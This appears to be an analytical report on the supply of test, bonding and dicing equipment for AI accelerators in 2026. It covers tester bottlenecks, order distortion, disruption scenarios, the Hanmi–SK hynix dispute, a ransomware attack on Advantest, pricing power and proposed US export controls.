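Advantest gave a broader explanation for the new forecast, citing strong growth in the tester market and its own results in the first half of the year. Quartr's summary of the call partly supports Sean, since it links higher shipments in the second half to faster expansion. Production capacity therefore probably limited Advantest's sales for part of 2026.

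A limit on Advantest's sales does not necessarily limit accelerator output. Suppose an OSAT has enough testers for this year's packages and orders 50 more for next year. If only 40 arrive on time, the tester maker has lost sales, but the OSAT can still test everything it receives this year. It loses output next year only if the other ten still haven't arrived when next year's packages do. Mochizuki mentions that investors worried in 2025 that Advantest's capacity was too small, but that worry was also about lost revenue.

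Spending in Taiwan also suggests that testing is under pressure. Chen (2026), in *Charts*, reports that the island's listed suppliers of chip equipment and components are growing nearly twice as fast as the chipmakers they serve, and attributes about two-thirds of the suppliers' growth to testing AI chips. Companies spend heavily on a step when they expect to need more of it. But the spending may be relieving an existing bottleneck or preventing a future one, so it cannot show that testing limits output now.

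Accelerators also share testers with other chips. Advantest (2026) said in July that demand for testers was growing faster than expected for CPUs, DRAM and the custom chips that run finished AI models. Quartr adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had created unexpected demand for CPUs. A surge in CPU testing could tie up testers needed for accelerators, but it would reduce accelerator output less than a surge in accelerator test time would, because factories can move V93000s from CPUs to the more valuable accelerators.

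Testers are most likely to become the bottleneck when a new generation of chips starts production. If an OSAT ordered machines for a 20-minute test and the finished chip needed 35 minutes, it would need 75 per cent more testers for the same number of packages. Even with delivery in three to four months, output could fall short for a quarter or two, and for much longer if the tester maker had run out of buffer.

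### Evidence that other steps bind first

Advantest ties its capacity plans for accelerator testers closely to the growth of advanced packaging at foundries and OSATs. It adds capacity for the longer tests that each new generation needs, plus a buffer, and expands again when demand begins to use up the buffer. It says it never wants to be "the critical path" for its customers' businesses, meaning the series of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project.

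If the plan works, packaging will run out before testers do. But the plan is only an intention, and a supplier is unlikely to tell investors that it is holding its customers back. Advantest's explanation for its longer forecasts is more informative. It said customers now look 18 months ahead because of the scale of the industry and constraints in advanced packaging and wafer production. Customers who must reserve packaging and wafers that far ahead evidently consider them scarce.

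Teradyne told investors in April 2026 that bottlenecks elsewhere could shift demand for its products and cause short-term peaks and dips. For example, a customer that cannot get the memory to build its packages has no reason to take delivery of testers for them. Some customers put off installing testers because other parts of the test cell were missing, so their bottleneck was in the test area but was not the tester itself.

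There is evidence that a shortage of HBM has reduced output. The shortage that analysts described in November was delaying Rubin and leaving too few chips to test. KYEC's first Rubin tests had already slipped because of changes to the chip's cooling. In both cases, testers lacked chips to test.

Memory makers test every HBM stack before selling it, so a shortage of memory testers could in principle cause a shortage of HBM. Teradyne's order backlog is a reason to consider this possibility. But Advantest expects the memory tester market to grow substantially over the next several years as new memory factories open, which suggests that factory space is the larger obstacle. A new memory factory takes years to build, while a memory maker that lacked only testers might have to wait six or nine months.

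A shortage of electric power limits how many accelerators buyers can use, but it affects production only after a delay, because factories can keep filling existing orders for a while. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the *BG2* podcast in late 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. A power shortage is therefore consistent with testers being fully used in the short term and with fewer tester orders later.

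| Constraint | Evidence in 2026 | Time needed to relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Analysts blame it for delays to a named accelerator | Years if memory makers need new factories |
| Wafers and advanced packaging | Customers plan 18 months ahead because of them | Often more than a year |
| SoC testers | Sales rise with the maker's capacity; no clear report of waiting packages | Months if the maker has a buffer, longer if parts run out |
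| Memory testers | Orders at one maker more than double its deliveries | Months, but harder to expand than SoC testers |
| Power | Microsoft's 2025 remark about chips in stock | Often years |

The evidence that HBM limits AI chip output is stronger than the evidence that testers do, because it connects a specific shortage to a specific loss of output. The public evidence in late 2026 shows an SoC tester supplier struggling to keep up with orders, but not accelerators waiting to be tested. A temporary tester shortage at one OSAT or for one chip is still quite possible, and outsiders might never hear of it.

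### Adding test to forecasts of AI computing supply

Forecasts of computing supply can leave out test capacity. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), a detailed forecast by the independent research group Epoch AI, considers four limits on the largest AI training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up as data moves through a very large system. Its estimate for chip manufacturing focuses on advanced packaging and HBM and has no separate limit for test capacity.

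Leaving test out is reasonable as long as tester makers stay ahead of packaging. The forecast would then miss any year in which they fell behind. An analyst can add test to such a forecast with one more term:

accelerator output = the smallest of the numbers that wafers, HBM, packaging and testers each allow

Solving the tester-demand formula for units gives the maximum number of units that the installed testers can handle. To keep up over time, the number of installed testers must grow as fast as the number of packages multiplied by the test time per package.

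In the fuller example, 10 million accelerators occupy 1,325 SoC testers. If packaging capacity and test time per package both grow by 50 per cent, they need 1,325 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2,980 testers. The additional 1,655 are about a third of what Advantest can now build in a year. If both double, they need 5,300 testers, and the additional 3,975 are about four-fifths of Advantest's annual capacity. Designers of CPUs and networking chips would then have to rely on the rest of that capacity and on whatever testers they could use from Teradyne.

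Both changes are hypothetical, but the calculation shows that fast growth in packaging strains tester supply much more when test time jumps in the same year. Forecasters therefore have most reason to watch the years when a new generation of accelerators replaces the old one. The buffer also matters more than the headline capacity, because only machines that other customers have not already claimed can meet unexpected demand.

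### How orders can overstate demand

Tester orders can be a poor guide to how many chips people eventually buy. In November 2026, KYEC president Gauss Chang warned that orders can diverge further from real demand at each step of the AI supply chain, making it hard for suppliers to judge how many chips end users want. Wang (2026), in *KYEC warns AI demand is amplifying semiconductor supply-chain risks*, also reports that Chang thinks rising chip prices and shorter product cycles make it harder to plan new capacity. The warning is notable because KYEC sells testing services and would normally benefit if people thought test capacity was scarce.

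Economists call this distortion the bullwhip effect. Suppose an OSAT has 100 testers and replaces ten a year. A client then predicts 20 per cent more chips, so the OSAT orders 20 testers on top of the usual ten, tripling its orders. If chip volumes then level off, orders fall back to about ten, and the tester maker loses two-thirds of its sales to the OSAT even though the OSAT is testing more chips than ever.

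Competition for the same work can inflate orders further. If the client asks two OSATs to prepare for the extra chips and each expects to win the contract, together they order 40 additional testers for work that needs 20.

Long delivery times have a similar effect. A factory that adds two testers a month and waits three months for delivery has six on order at any time. If the wait grows to nine months, it has to keep 18 on order to expand at the same rate. The tester maker receives 12 extra orders even though the factory's plans have not changed. This may explain some of the pressure on Advantest in 2024, when delivery times passed six months.

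Orders backed by cash are more reliable than unpaid forecasts. A chip designer that pays an OSAT to build capacity, as Nvidia does with KYEC, loses money if it exaggerates its needs. So do customers who pay Advantest in advance, if the payments are nonrefundable. A customer loses little if its unpaid forecast for 18 months ahead is wrong, and Advantest now uses such forecasts to plan its expansion.

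Tester makers could move from shortage to surplus within a few years. If Advantest reaches a capacity of 10,000 testers a year just as customers discover that they ordered too many, most of that capacity will stand idle, and used machines may also become available. An analyst can watch for this by comparing tester deliveries with the number of accelerators that reach data centres and with the hours OSATs use their machines. If deliveries keep rising while those hours fall, buyers already have more testers than they need.

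## Estimating the damage if a dominant supplier fails or refuses to sell

Losing a dominant supplier can harm chipmakers by stopping or slowing deliveries, limiting the remaining machines to some customers, and raising prices. An analyst should estimate these harms separately, because they differ in size and fall on different companies. The damage also depends on whether the disruption affects machines already in use. A factory fire can stop deliveries while service engineers keep working, but a commercial dispute or an export ban can stop deliveries and service at the same time.

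### How a halt in deliveries affects test capacity

A tester works for years, so factories can keep testing when its maker stops deliveries. What they lose first is growth. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that factories have 12,000 testers at the start of a year and plan to add 5,000. They would then have 17,000 at the end. If deliveries stop for six months, they have:

12,000 + 5,000 × 6/12 = 14,500 testers

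If factories start the year with 12,000 testers and plan to add 5,000, but a halt in supply means only half of those arrive, they would end the year with 14,500. That is about 15 per cent fewer than planned, but still 21 per cent more than at the start of the year. The same halt does less harm when the market is growing slowly. If factories had planned to add only 1,000 testers, they would end the year with 12,500 instead of 13,000, a shortfall of 4 per cent.

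A halt in deliveries early in the year removes more of that year's testing capacity than an equally long halt later on. If deliveries stop from July to December, the shortfall grows from zero to 2,500 testers over those six months, and factories lose 625 tester-years, the equivalent of 625 testers working for a full year. If deliveries stop from January to June, the shortfall reaches 2,500 testers by the middle of the year and stays there, so factories lose 1,875 tester-years. Planned capacity for the year is 14,500 tester-years, so the later halt removes 4 per cent of it and the earlier halt removes 13 per cent.

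The shortfall can also outlast the halt, because the maker has to build the missing machines on top of its normal orders. With 20 per cent spare capacity, it could build 1,000 extra testers a year, so it would need two and a half years to deliver the 2,500 missing ones.

A 15 per cent shortage of testers may reduce chip output by less than 15 per cent. If factories need only 14,000 testers for the packages they receive, they lose no output, but if they need 16,000, output falls by about 9 per cent. In late 2026 there is no clear public evidence that accelerators are waiting for testers, so a short halt would probably use up spare capacity first.

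Once testers are the bottleneck, however, each missing machine delays a lot of output. In the fuller example of tester demand, 1,325 SoC testers handle 10 million packages a year, or about 7,500 each. At $30,000 per package, each tester handles about $226 million of output a year, or more than $4 million a week. The rough estimates of Advantest's average price ranged from $1.8 million to $4.6 million, so a week's delay could hold up output worth about as much as the tester itself. The chipmaker would probably still sell many of those packages, but data centres would get them late.

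A competitor can fill part of the gap. Advantest's *Annual Securities Report and Business Report* lists seven main competitors in testers, but Teradyne is currently the only realistic replacement for testing accelerators. If a competitor can build 1,000 extra testers during the halt, but the customers that have already approved its machines need only 600, factories end the year with 15,100 testers. They would have 15,500 if every customer had approved both suppliers. A customer that starts approving a competitor's machines when deliveries stop would still not have finished six months later.

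### Why losing service or parts can be worse

Testers break down, and some repairs need the maker's engineers, software or spare parts. Suppose that 2 per cent of working testers develop such a fault each month, and that the maker withdraws service and stops deliveries in July. Factories have 14,500 testers at that point. After six months, the number still working is:

14,500 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 12,850

| Illustrative case | Working testers at year end | Compared with plan |
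|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 17,000 | |
| Six-month halt in deliveries | 14,500 | 15% fewer |
| Same halt, competitor supplies 600 | 15,100 | 11% fewer |
| Same halt, maker also withdraws service | About 12,850 | 24% fewer |

Without service, capacity falls below its July level rather than just failing to grow. The result depends heavily on the failure rate, which is invented here. At 0.5 per cent a month, about 14,070 testers would still work. A buyer can calculate its own rate from its repair records, counting only faults that its technicians could not fix.

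In DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply*, Elena Barbarini of the research firm Yole Group says service and spare parts are becoming a separate constraint as the number of installed machines grows. She adds that restricting spare parts can reduce effective capacity in some regions. Her article is mainly about wafer-making machines, but testers also need repairs.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much customers depend on a supplier's support and interface boards. Advantest's services and other products, which include both, brought in 109.2 billion yen in the year to March 2026, less than a tenth of its sales. If customers suddenly lost that support or those boards, they could lose the use of machines that cost far more.

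Probe cards can stop production even sooner because each usually fits only one chip design. Suppose a factory runs 40 test cells for one chip, keeps ten spare cards and loses five cards a month to wear or burnt needles. If its supplier stops deliveries, the spares run out after two months. After six months, only 20 cells can run, even though all 40 testers still work. The factory cannot begin wafer sort on a new chip, because it has no cards for that design.

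### Which customers would go short

When a supplier can fill only some of its orders, the number of accelerators chipmakers can produce also depends on which customers it supplies first. Suppose a fire leaves a tester maker able to deliver only 1,250 of the 2,500 testers on order, of which 1,000 are for accelerators and 1,500 for other chips. If it cuts every order in half, accelerator makers get 500. If it serves them first, they get all 1,000, and the other customers share the remaining 250, a sixth of what they ordered.

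The largest accelerator makers would probably fare better than the average buyer. Nvidia accounted for 228.3 billion yen of Advantest's sales in the year to March 2026, or 20.2 per cent, up from below 10 per cent the year before. TSMC accounted for another 11.1 per cent, and the top five customers for about half. A supplier that disappoints one of these companies risks losing more future business than one that disappoints a small chip designer. Some large customers have also paid in advance.

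A young company developing its first AI chip could lose all its deliveries in a shortage that barely affects Nvidia. Such a shortage might reduce competition between accelerator designers more than it reduces the total supply of AI computing. Contracts could change which buyers are supplied first, so a small buyer should find out whether its contract guarantees a delivery date or only lets the supplier deliver when it can.

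### The dispute between Hanmi and SK hynix

A dispute in 2025 shows how a supplier can put pressure on a customer through machines it has already sold. Hanmi, the leading maker of thermocompression bonders for HBM, began supplying SK hynix in 2017 and was its only source for most of the following years. TrendForce (2025), citing a Korean newspaper, put Hanmi's share of bonders for HBM3E at 90 per cent.

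In March 2025, SK hynix ordered 12 bonders worth about $29.6 million from another Korean company, Hanwha Semitech, according to Fan and Wu in *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*. Hanmi was already suing Hanwha for patent infringement. In April, Hanmi reportedly raised its prices to SK hynix by 25 to 28 per cent and withdrew its engineers from the HBM line at Icheon (Wang 2025, *The TC Bonder Drama*, citing Korean press accounts). It also began charging for maintenance that had been free. The price rise was the first since 2017, according to Tsai and Ke in *Hanmi hikes TCB equipment prices by nearly 30% for SK Hynix*.

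Hanmi could risk the confrontation because it had other buyers. Micron had reportedly just ordered around 50 bonders, and nearly 90 per cent of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025 came from abroad. A supplier loses little by refusing a customer when another will take the same machines. Refusal is therefore most likely when demand is strong, which is also when the customer most needs to expand.

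SK hynix responded by reviewing alternatives for everything it bought from Hanmi, not only bonders, according to TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025). The two companies had settled by late May. Tsai and Wang's *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order* reports that Hanmi confirmed its engineers were returning after SK hynix placed a $30.7 million order. The final price is not public, but if the order included a full 28 per cent price rise, the increase cost SK hynix about $6.7 million.

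The withdrawal lasted between one and two months. The press reports describe no resulting fall in HBM output, but SK hynix would have had little reason to publicise one. The bonders stayed in place, and SK hynix's own technicians may have been able to keep them running for a few weeks. The company also had another supplier. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) says that ASMPT of Singapore won an order for dozens of bonders in October 2024, although some reports in spring 2025 still called Hanmi the exclusive source.

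ASMPT benefited more than Hanwha. By December 2025, SK hynix was reportedly using about 50 bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT, and had ordered seven more from the company in November. Hanwha's machines were still not in use nine months after the order that set off the dispute, so buying a competitor's machine did not by itself give SK hynix a working alternative.

It is hard to tell how much business Hanmi lost because of the dispute. ASMPT was already gaining ground before the dispute, and TrendForce's sources disagree on whether the later patent fight between Hanmi and Hanwha helped ASMPT win the November order. SK hynix still ordered bonders worth 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) from Hanmi in June 2026, for delivery by early September, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026).

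### The cyberattack on Advantest

On 15 February 2026, Advantest detected unusual activity in its network. Four days later, it disclosed that an intruder appeared to have gained access to parts of the network and deployed ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays (Advantest (2026)). The company isolated the affected systems and brought in outside investigators.

Advantest's *IT System Incident Update* (2026), published on 4 March, says that production, shipments and customer support were still running. The company had shut down additional systems as a precaution and was still bringing some of them back 17 days after it detected a cyberattack. It acknowledged that this might cause operational difficulties for customers and suppliers, and offered them workarounds.

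Advantest's sales show no sign of serious damage from the attack. In January to March 2026, the quarter that included the attack, its SoC tester sales rose 44 per cent from the previous quarter. Total sales and profit both beat its January forecast. The company reported one-off operating expenses in that quarter but did not say whether the attack caused them.

A short interruption may not show up in quarterly sales, because a company can deliver late machines before the quarter ends. If Advantest had stopped all deliveries for 17 days, the loss at a rate of 5,000 testers a year would have been about 230 machines, or 1.4 per cent of the 17,000 in the illustration. The attack therefore provides little evidence about what a six-month halt would do. Sales figures also would not show whether some customers had waited longer for a repair or a software fix.

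A cyberattack can do harm that outlasts the interruption. Suppliers of test equipment may hold confidential information about customers' unreleased chips, and a leak could hurt those customers even if every tester arrived on time. As of 4 March, Advantest's investigators had seen no sign that anyone had published data from the attack, but they were still determining what the intruder might have copied.

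### What profit margins show about pricing power

A company has pricing power if it can raise prices without losing many sales. Advantest's profit margins have risen sharply during the AI boom, as might be expected of a supplier with pricing power and few competitors:

| Period | Operating profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2025 | 29.3% |
| Year to March 2026 | 44.2% |
| April to September 2026 | 54.0% |
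| Year to March 2027 | 51.9% (forecast, as reported by Quartr) |

But margins can rise for reasons other than higher prices. The company's accounts allow a breakdown of the 15-point increase in the year to March 2026. About 3 points came from other income and expenses, mainly because the company did not repeat a large write-down from the year before. Nearly 5 points came from economies of scale, as selling, administrative and research costs grew by 17.5 per cent while sales grew by 44.7 per cent. The remaining 7 points came from a fall in the cost of making the products, from 42.9 to 35.7 per cent of sales.

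Any price increases would show up mainly in those last 7 points. A price rise of about 20 per cent, with no change in the cost of each machine, would have been enough to produce them. Advantest instead credits a better product mix, meaning it sold more high-margin products.

The company's quarterly results provide some independent support for this explanation. *Advantest raises FY26 guidance after strong Q2 results* reports that gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, fell by 2.9 points to 62.2 per cent in July to September 2025, when SoC tester sales fell and memory tester sales rose. A year later, when SoC sales were booming, it was 71.1 per cent, according to Quartr's summary.

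But a shift from memory to SoC testers may not explain the whole 7 points. If SoC testers had a gross margin of 70 per cent and memory testers 50 per cent, moving a tenth of sales from memory to SoC would add only 2 points. Advantest must also have sold more expensive models within each category, cut its production costs or raised prices. In April 2026, it named more profitable memory testers and licensing income among the reasons for its strong fourth quarter.

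Product mix and pricing power may both contribute to high margins. Advanced SoC testers may earn more because they are better machines, because buyers have few alternatives, or both. Advantest's share is highest in high-performance computing, so a shift in its sales towards those products also increases the proportion going to customers with the least choice.

Exchange rates explain less of Advantest's higher margin. The yen was slightly stronger against the dollar in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, so the dollar rate cannot account for that year's higher margin. The yen then weakened by 14 yen to the dollar between the first halves of the 2025 and 2026 financial years. In April, Advantest estimated that a one-yen fall would add 4 billion yen to a full year's operating profit. By that estimate, the weaker yen added about 28 billion yen over six months, an eighth of the increase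 in profit. It also raised reported sales, so its effect on the margin was smaller still.

Advantest's latest margins also include a temporary benefit. The company said in July 2026 that it had reversed an earlier write-down of old inventory and did not expect to do so regularly. Its October forecast implies an operating margin of about 50 per cent for October 2026 to March 2027, four percentage points lower than in the previous six months.

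Advantest's response to rising memory prices may be better evidence of its pricing power than its past margins are. It is considering passing on part of the extra cost, depending on the product and the customer. If it had unlimited pricing power, it could pass on the whole cost to every customer. Nvidia, which provides a fifth of Advantest's sales and may have a second supplier, is well placed to resist a price increase.

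Hanmi's reported price rise is clearer evidence of pricing power than Advantest's margins, because it applied to one kind of machine and one customer. Hanmi had an operating margin of 46 per cent in 2024, the year before the dispute, according to Fan and Wu. To find out whether Advantest has raised its prices, an analyst would need quotations for the same tester configuration in different years. It would also help to compare Advantest's margins with those of Teradyne's semiconductor test business. Strong demand would be a likely cause if both companies' margins had risen equally, while Advantest's dominant position would be a more plausible cause if only its margins had risen.

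Even a large price rise would do little harm to AI chip production. In the fuller example, buying 1,325 testers at $1.8 million to $4.6 million each costs about $50 to $120 per package when spread over five years. A 25 per cent rise in tester prices would therefore add $12 to $30 to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator. The increase would be larger if all testing costs rose by 25 per cent. Wing VC estimates that these costs amount to 5 to 7 per cent of a chip's price, so the increase would be up to 1.75 per cent of that price.

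The small cost of testers per chip also makes a price rise easier to impose. A chipmaker will rarely refuse to buy a tester to save a few dollars per chip if doing so could delay its $30,000 accelerators. Higher prices would mostly move profit from chip companies to their equipment suppliers, but they could do more damage to an OSAT locked into a fixed price for testing, or to makers of cheap chips, for whom testing is a larger share of the cost.

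### Points of failure that suppliers share

A second supplier offers less protection if the same event can stop both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2 per cent chance of a long halt in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of an event that stops both, such as a shortage of a part they both need, the risk of losing both rises to about 0.54 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

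For testers, the best-documented example is the parts that Advantest and Teradyne both need. If the shortages of DRAM and FPGAs became severe, Teradyne might be unable to increase production just when Advantest's customers turned to it. Advantest says it has long-term contracts for some parts and stocks partly processed wafers that can later be finished into chips for its testers. These measures protect Advantest's deliveries but might leave a competitor with fewer parts.

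Advantest's sites in Japan are close together. Its Gunma factory and largest Japanese research centre are in neighbouring towns north-west of Tokyo, and a smaller research centre is in the adjoining prefecture of Saitama. A major earthquake could therefore stop a factory and leave many of the engineers who might help restart it unable to get to work. Outside Japan, the company has factories in Cheonan, South Korea, and in Arizona, where its subsidiary Essai makes test sockets. Its German subsidiary has more than 1,100 employees.

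Damage in Gunma would probably affect memory testers more than SoC testers, because a contract manufacturer builds the SoC testers. That manufacturer's second factory will protect against a fire in the first, but not against the manufacturer's bankruptcy or a cyberattack on its whole network. Buyers should also ask whether Teradyne's machines come from the same manufacturer, or from factories that rely on the same port or power supply.

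The customers are concentrated too. Hunt and Zwetsloot, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that some parts of the chip supply chain, including the manufacture of the most advanced processors, are concentrated in regions with higher risks of natural disasters and geopolitical conflict. Many of the testers for those processors are in Taiwan. If an earthquake there destroyed a tenth of the 12,000 testers in the illustration, replacing the 1,200 lost machines would take nearly three months of deliveries. New testers from Japan or the United States would not restore output until the local packaging lines and power supplies worked again.

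## Deciding whether to restrict test and packaging tools to a rival country

A government can also cut off a rival country's supply of machines by refusing export licences. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already block sales to China of some of the machines that make advanced wafers, and in December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would extend these controls. Testers, bonders and dicing machines differ from wafer-making machines in ways that affect whether similar controls would work on them.

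### What an export control needs in order to work

An export control achieves little if the rival can buy the same machine from another country, so there must be few suppliers, and their governments must act together. The control also gains little time if companies in the rival country can soon make an adequate machine themselves. A ban does little damage elsewhere if factories use the tool mainly for advanced chips, but banning a tool used for every kind of chip also hurts makers of car and phone chips, and suppliers lose sales that posed no threat.

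In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan (2021) uses "chokepoint" to mean something that advanced chip production requires and only the United States and its allies make. Khan recommends refusing most licences for the most advanced lithography machines, but advises against one country acting alone when other countries have suppliers.

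Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines meet all four conditions. ASML is the only maker, the Dutch and US governments both block sales to China, and chip factories need the machines only for their finest circuits. China would also find lithography machines much harder to replace than etching or deposition tools, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on China and technology. Late-stage equipment compares less well:

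| Tool | Governments that matter most | Chinese alternatives | Use outside advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machine | Netherlands, United States | Furthest behind | Very little |
| SoC tester | Japan, United States | Adequate for simple chips, well behind for accelerators | Very wide |
| Memory tester | Japan, United States | Behind for the fastest memory | Wide |
| Thermocompression bonder for HBM | South Korea, Singapore | Early products | Limited |
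| Dicing machine | Japan | Established makers of simpler saws | Very wide |

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill with a similar test, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its Senate sponsors said it would deny adversaries "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Under the bill's original text, officials would list equipment that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026).

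That definition leaves out the fourth condition. A dicing saw could qualify because Chinese saws are worse than Disco's best, even if they are good enough for most of the chips that Chinese factories cut.

### Why a general-purpose tester is hard to control

Advantest said in July that Chinese customers accounted for about 19 per cent of its sales in mid-2026, and that SoC testers made up 80 to 85 per cent of those sales. If China's share holds for the year to March 2027, Chinese customers will buy about 354 billion yen ($2.4 billion) of the company's products, including $1.9 billion to $2 billion of SoC testers. At the rough average prices estimated earlier, that is between 400 and 1,100 SoC testers.

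Chinese factories would need only a small part of their test equipment for accelerators. In the fuller example of tester demand, a million accelerators a year occupy about 133 SoC testers. That is at most a third of the SoC testers Chinese factories buy from Advantest in one year, and they already own many others.

A licensing officer who wanted to allow testers for phone chips but block testers for accelerators would have to catch very small numbers of machines, because thirteen can test 100,000 accelerators a year. Advantest says customers can configure the test capacity they buy for different applications, so a buyer's honest description of a machine's purpose may be out of date a year later.

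A narrower control could cover the tester parts that AI accelerators need most, such as the modules that supply very high currents to a single chip. Because Advantest sells modules separately, the rule would have to cover upgrades to existing testers as well as new ones. The modules may be useful for data-centre CPUs and networking chips too, so this control would still affect some ordinary trade. It would affect much less than a ban on all SoC testers.

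Losing the best testers would also do less harm than losing the best lithography machines. Without the right lithography machine, a factory may be unable to print a circuit, or may be able to do so only at great expense. But it can make up for poor testers by running them for longer or buying more. If a Chinese tester took four times as long as a V93000, testing a million accelerators would require about 530 testers instead of 133.

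A machine that missed more faults would reduce its users' output but would not stop production. In the earlier example of a ten-component package, weaker testing of every component would leave the manufacturer with about 9 per cent fewer good accelerators from the same parts, a loss that matters more if HBM is scarce. Some chipmakers could also send wafers to a test company in a third country unless that country banned the service too.

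### HBM bonders and dicing machines

Bonders for HBM are a better target because memory makers use them mainly to build the stacks that accelerators need. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, so Chinese accelerator designers increasingly depend on domestic memory makers, especially ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Restricting bonders would support the HBM restrictions.

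Restricting sales of the bonders used to stack memory chips would need cooperation from South Korea and Singapore, the home countries of Hanmi and ASMPT, while most of the diplomacy on chipmaking tools has involved Japan and the Netherlands. The restriction would also have to come early, because a Chinese memory maker could equip a sizeable production line from a stockpile of a few dozen machines. SK hynix was reportedly using only about 50 bonders for HBM4 in December 2025.

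The original MATCH Act targeted an earlier step in HBM production. It required officials to control the tools that etch and fill the through-silicon vias in memory stacks. Other products, including image sensors, also use these vias, so the tools are not exclusive to AI chips either.

Dicing machines are the weakest candidate for restriction. Almost every chip needs cutting, and Chinese companies already sell saws. GL Tech of Zhengzhou, for example, owns ADT, a long-established Israeli saw maker. Equipment that can thin a wafer to a few tens of microns without breaking it would be a more specific target, because the tallest HBM4 stacks need layers that thin.

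### Chinese makers of testers and bonders

Huafeng Test & Control in Beijing and Changchuan Technology in Hangzhou are the best-known Chinese tester makers. Huafeng built its business on testers for analogue and power chips, which need far fewer digital connections than an accelerator. It has since developed a machine for SoCs. Changchuan makes testers for a wider range of chips, as well as handlers and probers, so it could supply much of a test cell by itself.

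Neither company needs to match the V93000 to take business from foreign suppliers. Chinese makers are already a risk to Teradyne in car and industrial testing, which is close to Huafeng's original market. Wing VC judged them generations behind in the most advanced SoC testers, though it gave no measurements, so they probably pose little threat in accelerator testing for now.

Older data suggest the same. In 2021, Khan and colleagues listed testing tools among China's chokepoints. Chinese companies supplied between 9.6 and 15 per cent of all chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Nearly all of the Chinese-supplied equipment was for older generations of chips.

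These figures are too broad to give Huafeng's or Changchuan's share of the tester market. Advantest's sales are better evidence of whether the two companies have displaced foreign testers. Advantest says China has stayed at around 20 per cent of its sales. At that share, its Chinese sales were about 226 billion yen in the year to March 2026, so 354 billion this year would be a rise of more than half. Chinese tester makers may be growing even faster, but by mid-2026 they had not stopped Advantest's growth in their home market.

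Public figures could miss some progress. CSIS warns that Huawei makes chip equipment for its own network of factories and publishes no separate accounts for this business. Huawei also designs AI accelerators, so it could be a customer willing to spend a year making a domestic tester work, which is what new tester makers find hardest to get.

Chinese bonder makers are at an earlier stage in HBM. Piotech, which mainly makes deposition tools, also sells machines that bond whole wafers, but most HBM production joins individual dies or stacks of them. Smaller Chinese companies have introduced thermocompression bonders, but a machine that works in a demonstration can still be too slow or unreliable for a production line, as Hanwha's nine-month wait at SK hynix suggests. Orders from CXMT for volume production would be stronger evidence that they are ready than a product launch.

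### What the rules cover in December 2026

The United States introduced its current system of controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It has not substantively changed them since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, which lists "advanced testers" among the equipment already controlled. China still buys hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of SoC testers from Advantest every quarter, so the controls cannot cover all SoC testers. Exporters therefore have to check each machine against the control list.

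Japan's 2023 controls cover 23 types of equipment, mostly for printing, coating, etching and cleaning wafers. The only entry for inspection machines covers those that check the masks used in EUV lithography. The Dutch controls focus on lithography and deposition, and the government added some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Both lists therefore concentrate on wafer production rather than on ordinary testers and dicing saws.

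US rules also restrict sales to factories that make advanced chips, but these rules can miss test and packaging equipment. In October 2023 the Commerce Department excluded assembly, test and packaging steps from one of its main restrictions if those steps do not change a chip's technology level. That restriction could therefore cover the factory that made the wafers but not a separate packaging plant.

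Rules on servicing and spare parts differ more sharply between countries. American companies may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories. Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies do so, even on machines whose sale they would no longer permit, ChinaTalk reports. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to the article.

The MATCH Act aims to close this gap. As introduced, it gave allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology. The sponsors have since narrowed it considerably:

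| | Original bill, 2 April 2026 | Revised draft, mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans for the whole country | Immersion lithography, cryogenic etching, through-silicon via tools and others | Immersion lithography kept; many others removed, including cryogenic etching |
| Named buyers | Several Chinese chipmakers, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers | CXMT, YMTC and SMIC facilities that may not buy US tools |
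| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, without a policy of refusal |

Freifeld (2026), reporting on the revised draft for Reuters, writes that the first version of the bill had alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). This is too strong as a claim about all chips, because China makes many older types and some advanced ones.

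On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened MATCH Act. Former White House official Chris McGuire said the act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Two other measures in the bill concern exports and tracking of AI chips. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). As of 9 December the bill was not yet law.

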